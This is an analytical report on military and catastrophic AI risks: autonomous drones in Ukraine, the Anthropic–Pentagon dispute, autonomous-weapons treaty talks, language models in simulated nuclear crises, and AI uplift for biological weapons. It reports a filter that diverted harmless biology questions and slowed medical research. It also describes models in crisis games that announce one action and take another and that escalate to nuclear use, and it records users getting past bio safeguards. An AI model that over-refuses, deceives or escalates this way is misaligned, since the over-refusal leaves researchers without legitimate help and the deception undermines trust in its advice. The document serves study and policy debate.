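The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes a demonstration in which the software spotted a decoy of a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, well before the pilot could have. The pilot told the interceptor to follow it and later pressed a button to attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister at the time, said one company had automated 95% of the interception process. The remaining 5% may include the decision to attack, so the figure is a poor measure of human control.

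Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, argues that Ukraine would lose if Russia let machines decide in microseconds while Ukrainians took minutes or hours. His argument is strongest for interceptors, because their targets usually have nobody on board. It is more troubling when applied to attacks on people, because Russia could reason the same way, and each side would then have a reason to remove human approval before the other did.

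Soldiers also try to hide from the software. CSIS reports that the software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but that its models need constant new data because each side keeps finding better ways to evade them. For example, the software might recognise a familiar kind of netting but fail if soldiers change it.

Other failures are more basic. During one field test, light rain temporarily sent a drone off course, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). Newser reports that AI drones have short battery lives and are often less precise than a skilled pilot. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

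Recognising a person isn't enough to make an attack lawful. SkyFall has tested its software on colleagues who walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers, and the software located one of them. But the laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and software that can locate a soldier may not be able to detect that he is surrendering.

### Whether cheap drones could kill on a massive scale

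If every drone needs a pilot, an attacker can fly only as many drones at once as he has pilots. If software flies the drones and chooses their targets, one person could in principle launch thousands. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have argued that cheap autonomous drones could therefore become weapons of mass destruction.

Piloted drones already cause many casualties. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 819,000 video-verified drone strikes in 2025, nearly a third of them against personnel, according to Gamereactor's *Ukraine says drones now destroy over 80% of enemy targets*. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) claims that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets in June 2026 and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 troops, or roughly one casualty for every seven targets. These figures are one side's or unofficial, and they describe a whole army fighting for months.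 Autonomy would matter most to someone who wanted to kill as many people in a day with far fewer helpers.

A small drone carries a small explosive, so suppose each hit kills one person. With a hit rate of 75%, an attacker would have to get about 133,000 drones past the defences to kill 100,000 people. If defenders shot down 55% of the drones, the attacker would have to launch nearly 300,000.

At $600 each, those drones would cost about $180 million and equal about 15% of Ukraine's production in 2024. A state at war could afford them. A small group would find it very hard to buy, arm and hide so many, though it could still kill hundreds of people with far fewer.

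Even without pilots, the attack would need thousands of people to launch the drones, unless automatic launchers replaced them too. If each flight took a pilot 15 minutes, 300,000 flights would need about 9,400 pilots working an eight-hour day. Setting up each drone for launch might take five minutes, which would require another 3,100 people. Autonomy would therefore cut the workforce by about three quarters.

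The assumed hit rate favors the attacker. CSIS's figure of 70–80% is for drones used in Ukraine, where a pilot has usually chosen the target. After the first explosions, civilians could also go indoors, where a small drone would have trouble finding them.

The short range of small drones protects distant targets less than it seems to, because careful smuggling can bring the drones within reach. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to places near Russian air bases and said they hit 41 aircraft. Dnes.bg reports that when some of the drones lost their signal, AI kept them on their planned route.

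Jamming doesn't stop autonomous drones, but interceptors, guns and walls can still stop them. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones by September, while Russia planned to spend $12 billion on building more. Ukraine also has a network of listening stations, costing about $500 each, that detect drones by sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away. Countries at peace rarely have such defences around their cities, so a surprise attack there could meet much less resistance than one in Ukraine.

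Mass killing with autonomous drones is therefore plausible for a large state and much less so for a small group. Large states already have other ways to kill 100,000 people, but autonomous drones would require fewer willing people, which could be important in itself. Unless someone had built in a limit, software would carry out an order to attack civilians that a pilot could refuse.

### Whether drones have transformed war

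Fedorov, who has since left the defence ministry, said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The ministry put their share of confirmed targets destroyed at more than 80%. Either figure would be a large change from earlier wars, but both may overstate what drones contribute. Ukrainian drone units earn points for verified strikes and can spend those points on equipment, so they have a strong reason to record every hit. The figures may also miss the effect of artillery that keeps soldiers in their trenches without hitting them.

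According to Gamereactor, studies from military think tanks find that drones complement infantry, artillery and armour but do not replace them, particularly when an army has to hold ground. There are exceptions. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced what he called the first capture of a Russian position by drones and ground robots alone, but it was a single position and its defenders surrendered. Unmanned operations also aren't necessarily autonomous. People steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation in December 2024.

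Each side has also adapted to the other's drones. Electronic jamming spread in 2023, and in 2024 Russia introduced drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Makarchuk, a Ukrainian industry figure, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing. This is consistent with the high hit rates for guided drones, because most drones had no such guidance. The sceptics have a good case that new drones give an army only a temporary advantage, but a weapon can cause huge losses without deciding who wins.

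### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over whether the military could use Claude for "all lawful uses". During negotiations over a $200 million contract, the company insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, it argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions. The Pentagon replied that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military operates.

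After talks broke down in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He made the label official on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. One of the laws he used exists to protect military systems from foreign sabotage. Later in March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the label. The military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran at the time, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

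Two courts have since reached different results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Her ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude but not punish the company more widely (Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026)). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that they didn't matter. In its view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

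The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

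Both sides have a reasonable concern. An army can't plan an operation around software that may refuse to take part, although Lin pointed out in March that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude. The 17 former national security officials who support Anthropic warn that developers will hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for it.

The dispute shows that the Pentagon wouldn't accept a contract that ruled out putting Claude in charge of an autonomous weapon, but not that it planned to do this. Restrictions on Claude would do little to stop the drones now in Ukraine. Azhnyuk says his drones use a very different kind of AI, which recognises images and runs on a small onboard computer. An army can get such software without going to a frontier AI company.

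### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. According to a UN transcript, the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. That left the main decision to the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November.

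Before the conference, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal and it failed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had caused some formal sessions to be cancelled (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)). Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol (LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026)), even though its own companies are developing autonomous weapons.

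Early on 21 November, the members agreed on a weaker plan. Government experts have two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. This goes slightly further than their previous mandate to formulate "a set of elements" of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

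Some observers and former military officials want states to consider talks outside the convention, where no single country could block them. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines that way, but Russia and the United States never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out some of the countries best able to build them but still discourage others from using them.

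The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules the Lupynis would probably be legal, because a pilot selects its target, but a drone that searched for soldiers by itself would not be. Inspectors could have trouble telling the two apart, because both need a camera and a small computer, and a software update might turn one into the other. Blake Richards and his co-authors expected people to notice a government building autonomous weapons of mass destruction and to take it as a warning. But if a software update is enough, a government could stockpile drones with terminal guidance and remove the human approval later, without building a new factory that others might notice.

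## AI advice in a nuclear crisis

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But AI could shape the warnings, intelligence and list of options that a leader relies on to make that decision, so it could make nuclear war more likely even if it controls no weapons. The RAND researchers thought some people would probably survive such a war, but it could still be the worst catastrophe in history.

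### How advice could lead to war

AI might leave leaders less time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and some of that time is spent detecting it and alerting the leader. Software that finished the analysis five minutes sooner would give the leader five more minutes to think. But if it also helped both sides move their forces faster, each would have less time to work out what the other was doing. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) expects AI to shorten the time for human judgment. He also fears that commanders under pressure will choose from a software-generated list of responses that may leave out more creative ways to end a crisis.

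AI could also give a false or overconfident warning. Real attacks are so rare that even a very good system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a real attack comes once a century and the system has a 99% chance of detecting it, but also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Over the century it would give about 37 false alarms, so any particular alarm would have less than a 3% chance of being real. Even if AI made false alarms ten times rarer, nearly four in five alarms would still be false. A leader who saw "99%" on a screen could easily mistake it for the probability of an attack. Kimball points out that people under stress are prone to automation bias, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

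In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with more than five. That expectation didn't come from the satellite system, so it gave him grounds to overrule the warning.

The third danger is that a country will fear for its hidden weapons. Nuclear powers keep some weapons on submarines or mobile launchers so that they can strike back after an attack, which gives a rival a strong reason not to attack first. AI might find these weapons by searching huge numbers of satellite images and sonar recordings. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and its rival has a 50% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is only about one in 1,000. If AI raised the chance for each submarine to 95%, the chance of finding all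 ten would be about 60%. (This assumes that finding one submarine doesn't make it easier to find the others.)

Even if the AI didn't work, a government that wrongly believed its submarines were exposed might launch early to avoid losing them. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that AI can improve both warning and targeting, but that the new uncertainty could destabilise deterrence and lead to inadvertent escalation.

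### Language models as national leaders

No language model is publicly known to have advised a leader in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have studied simulated crises. In the first well-known study, published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

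Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of an invented nuclear power. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all, and in three of the games a model played a copy of itself. On every turn, each side assessed the crisis and predicted its rival's next move in writing. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

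The models chose from 30 options, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven involved diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The last ten ran from hinting at nuclear weapons to attacking the rival's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a score from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

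In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, a limited strike on a military target. This figure may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it counts every option at or above that level, and two of the higher options are only threats of a larger attack. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

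| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose something short of all-out war and the simulation escalated that choice to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

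No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Threats seldom worked. The other side backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions.

### Deception and credibility

The models often announced one thing and did another. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions roughly matched its announcements 84% of the time, which gave its rivals reason to trust it. At the middle levels of escalation, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. Gemini, which described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait", kept to its announcements only half the time overall.

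Rival models exploited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but still predicted only another threat.

Credibility didn't reliably prevent escalation. Claude's rivals usually rated it as credible, yet when it played a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Most theories of deterrence hold that a believable threat makes a rival more cautious, but in this game both sides seem to have believed the threats and escalated anyway.

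Rivera and colleagues found sudden escalation that was hard to explain, whereas these newer models wrote detailed reasons and managed their reputations over many turns. But the two studies used different games, so the models may have changed less than the results suggest. A model's written reasons also may not be what produced its choice, although Payne had the models write their assessments before they chose.

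### How much the rules explain

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference between the two actions was larger. A big enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but the victory conditions did not depend on how many people died. A side that made a concession would normally have lost territory, which makes it less surprising that nobody made one.

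The instructions added to the pressure to escalate. In one scenario, each model was told that its rival was preparing a nuclear attack and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in this scenario. In another, the models were told that backing down would drive away their allies. GPT-5.2 explained one of its nuclear escalations by writing that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)". That reasoning is sensible in a game, but a real president would have other things to lose besides territory.

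The models may also have been imitating their training data. Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One leader is young and Harvard-educated, and the other is an older party boss who likes dramatic gestures, so a model could easily recognise Kennedy and Khrushchev. The training data includes Cold War strategy books, some of which treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and Payne suggests this is one reason the models used them so readily. It probably also includes novels about nuclear war, few of which end in a quiet compromise.

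But the rules explain only part of the models' behavior. GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns without going beyond hints about nuclear weapons, so restraint was possible. And when models behave differently under the same rules, some of the difference must come from the models themselves.

The evidence for this is thin because there were only 21 games. If deadlines had made no difference to GPT-5.2, there would still have been about a 3% chance that its six losses included all four open-ended games. The deadlines also came with different stories, as Payne acknowledges, so some of the effect he attributes to time pressure may have come from a frightening story.

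### Asking for advice one question at a time

Jensen and colleagues asked models for recommendations without having them play a game. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country asking for advice and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected 380,560 responses.

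These questions have no correct answers, so the main score is the share of responses that recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons. It ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A program that picked options at random would score 40%. Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

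GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and the contrast is striking.

| | Crisis games | Single questions |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Invented | Real |
| Decisions | About 16 turns per game | One per scenario |
| Options | 30 | 5 |
| What counts as winning | Territory | Nothing |
| GPT-5.2 and nuclear use | Reached that level or higher in 64% of appearances | Under 2% of answers |

A game offers more chances to use nuclear weapons, which explains part of the gap. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the stories and the pressure that builds up between two rivals. Neither figure measures GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons, because its choices depend so heavily on the situation.

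Three of the eight models made nuclear recommendations more often when the researchers added a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Changing which country the models advised made a bigger difference. On average, they recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

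The models often gave conflicting answers to the same prompt, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use them as advisers. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended nuclear and non-nuclear options in different answers, so an official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes have got it by asking again.

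The multiple-choice format is artificial too. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. They often proposed combining options or adding conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, which is closer to what a human adviser might say.

### What simulations can't show about leaders

Neither study included human players, so neither can show that AI models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The nearest comparison is a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models' responses can be more aggressive. The simulation had no nuclear options, and the models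 tested are now old.

Human players wouldn't settle the matter either, because they also know that nobody will die. Leaders have faced real nuclear crises, but none has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne suggests that this restraint may rest partly on a fear that models lack. He also considers that the world may just have been lucky, in which case the models' behaviour is a less reassuring guide to what people might do.

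Simulations are better evidence about advice. If a model gives opposite recommendations in response to the same question, its advice is unreliable whether or not the crisis is real. If a deadline makes a cautious model aggressive, a test without deadlines could give officials false confidence in it. But a president might ignore the advice, or ask a general who disagrees with it. An experiment in which experienced officials handled the same crisis with and without a model's help would show more about the danger. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together, and for human answers to their own scenarios.

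### Whether better information could calm a crisis

AI might also prevent a war. Much of the fear in a crisis comes from not knowing what the other side is doing. Software that compared data from several kinds of sensors could show that an apparent missile launch was a fault in one satellite, or that troops near a border were on a routine exercise. In the earlier example, making false alarms ten times rarer would cut them from 37 a century to about four, leaving fewer occasions for a leader to make a terrible mistake.

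In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) argues that AI could help keep nuclear weapons safe and secure, improve planning and maintenance, and strengthen human oversight. He still wants governments to put avoiding catastrophe first and leave critical decisions to people. Payne's games include an example of how a good adviser might help. When Claude received a report that an attack was imminent, it described the intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps" and noted that acting on it could start the war it was meant to prevent. Claude had begun that game by returning its forces to their starting positions.

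Better information doesn't always calm people, though. Surveillance that can show a rival's missile launchers are staying in their bases can also show where to aim, so the rival may feel less safe even if the country watching feels safer. AI is therefore most likely to reduce the danger when it improves warning without threatening the other side's ability to strike back. That may be hard to achieve, because the same sensors and software can often be used for both warning and targeting.

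### What governments have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out their statements. President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, and the Trump administration renewed the American commitment in May 2026. India told the United Nations in October that humans should make that decision, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

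These promises mostly concern the final decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France went further and promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover warning and planning systems, but it isn't clear how much a person would have to do. An analyst who forwarded an AI system's warning without checking it might count as "involved". The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI tools in assisting nuclear operations, and no active talks among the main nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle of human control.

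Some of the same governments have resisted a broader rule. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Their votes suggest that agreement on human control of the final decision to launch won't easily extend to the systems that support that decision, though they don't show that these governments plan to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon.

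The latest understanding between the United States and China is broader but vaguer. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says only that Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

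Lin notes that countries would have trouble verifying limits on one another's AI, since an inspector can count missiles much more easily than check what software an analyst uses. Kimball suggests regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. He also wants countries to give up plans for rapid nuclear retaliation. Whatever software they used, leaders who didn't have to respond within minutes could have people check a warning first. But a country will wait only if it believes that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, and better AI surveillance could weaken that belief.

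## AI help with biological weapons

A biological weapon is a disease or toxin that someone spreads on purpose. Only governments have built nuclear weapons, but a small group with the right training might in principle make a biological one. A disease that passes between people could keep killing long after the attack. The RAND researchers couldn't decide whether such a disease might cause extinction, but it could be a catastrophe even if it killed far fewer people.

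AI adds to the danger of biological weapons only if it gives an attacker uplift, meaning that the attacker achieves more with it than with the other tools available. For example, a chatbot gives no uplift if it only repeats a textbook the attacker already owns.

### Where AI might help

An attack has several stages, and AI is thought to help with some much more than others.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | How AI might help |
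|---|---|---|
| Intent | A wish to cause mass harm | Hardly at all |
| Knowledge | An understanding of the science and a workable plan | Most, because models can explain, plan and answer questions |
| Hands-on skill | The ability to do the laboratory work | Somewhat, by advising on what to try and what went wrong |
| Materials | Supplies and equipment | Little public evidence |
| Release | A way to cause the intended harm | Little public evidence |

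Help with one stage has limited value if the others remain difficult. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting the science right and a 2% chance of managing everything else, so its overall chance of success is 1%. Perfect scientific advice would raise that only to 2%.

The stage that holds an attacker back also depends on who the attacker is. A lone amateur may have only the intent. A government may have the laboratories and staff but fear retaliation, which Broad and Metz describe as a strong reason for restraint. AI would do little to change that fear, though it might speed up an existing weapons programme.

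### Tacit knowledge

The main sceptical argument is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that written instructions do not convey. People learn much of this work by watching someone experienced, practising, and finding out what a failing experiment looks like. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the real obstacle to making biological weapons, a machine that produces more text won't remove it.

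Some historical evidence supports the argument. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers.

Unlike a book, a chatbot lets a beginner send a photograph of a failed experiment, ask what went wrong and try again. Researchers can test whether this makes up for having no teacher.

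### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such test so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

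Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five laboratory tasks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Three of the tasks were the core of the test because together they resembled work that could be misused.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so AI gave no apparent benefit on this measure. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

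Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success by a quarter or made it more than two and a half times as high. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

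The same statistical model estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, presumably because the hardest task largely determines who finishes. Multiplying an uplift of 1.42 for each of the three tasks would have given nearly 2.9.

### What the trial can and can't rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

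By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. That would be expensive because each person needs weeks in a laboratory.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If the 2025 models had turned beginners into competent technicians, far more than four of the 77 should have finished.

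The study gives mixed support to the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn laboratory work by watching it. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at one task that specialists had expected to be hard without a mentor. On another task, the AI users struggled partly because the models kept recommending the wrong materials, a failure of knowledge that a better model could correct.

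The conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they tested the tasks separately, so finishing them didn't show that anyone could run a whole project alone. But a determined person could work for longer than eight weeks, or get better at using AI than the AI group, two in five of whom never sent the models a picture.

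The models tested are also now old. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

AI made a much bigger difference when beginners worked entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times refers to the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy rose somewhat less, but still more than tripled. The smaller effect in the laboratory suggests that AI helps more with knowledge than with hands-on skill, though the two studies used different people and tasks.

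### What Anthropic concluded about its own models

Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background make biological weapons. It had not found that the model was dangerous. Opus 4 was also one of the models in Hong's trial, whose modest results are compatible with Anthropic's caution.

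Its assessments of later models are more worrying. Anthropic uses two thresholds:

- **CB-1** means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon.
- **CB-2** means that a model could take the place of the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of *new* weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgment was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

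None of this contradicts the trial, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners using models from a year earlier, while Anthropic was describing organisations with money and staff using a much stronger model. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model may help a trained scientist more than a student.

The CB-2 verdict also depends on a definition that Anthropic changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 sounds very close to the old wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the new definition covers only the replacement of experts, not other ways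 AI could help. There is a reasonable case for a more precise definition, but the change makes the "below the threshold" verdict less reassuring.

Anthropic has acted as though the danger is real. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. This inconvenienced many people with harmless questions. In August it narrowed the filter, which cut diverted questions by about 85% in its tests, but the filter still diverts professional work in fields where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for harm. This caution slows medical research, such as vaccine development, which sometimes requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine targets.

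### The research projects in Anthropic's September report

The five cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are less clear-cut than some accounts suggest. Describing a report published on 10 September, Broad and Metz wrote that Anthropic had foiled several efforts that could have led to biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) used similar language.

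The researchers were working scientists, and the company said it did "not assert that they intended harm". It banned the accounts it found, but usually after Claude had already helped:

- In one case the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The people running the service behind it regained access within days, and Claude later helped to edit documents from the same research.
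- A researcher in another country worked with Claude for weeks. The filters kept the riskiest work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help.
- Claude drafted an entire grant application for a customer in about an hour, because the filter didn't treat the project as off limits.
- The last two projects, on toxins, went ahead largely without interference. Anthropic had designed the filter mainly to stop beginners from making known weapons, and these researchers were designing new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

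A user's intent is hard to establish even with full access to their conversations. Anthropic points out that most scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers hostile and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases are good evidence that scientists doing sensitive work want the leading American models and that some will go to considerable trouble to get them. They don't show that anyone has built a weapon with AI. They also don't show how much Claude sped up the research, since nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without it.

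Anthropic concludes that filters aren't enough and that companies should offer their strongest biology tools only to users they have vetted. It sells such access, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Andrew Weber, who was responsible for biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, told The New York Times much the same. He wants to deny these models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says are still developing banned biological weapons. Companies can vet users and apply filters only for models they run themselves.

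### What outsiders can check

Hong and colleagues published their methods and registered their plan before the trial, so anyone can compare the plan with the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

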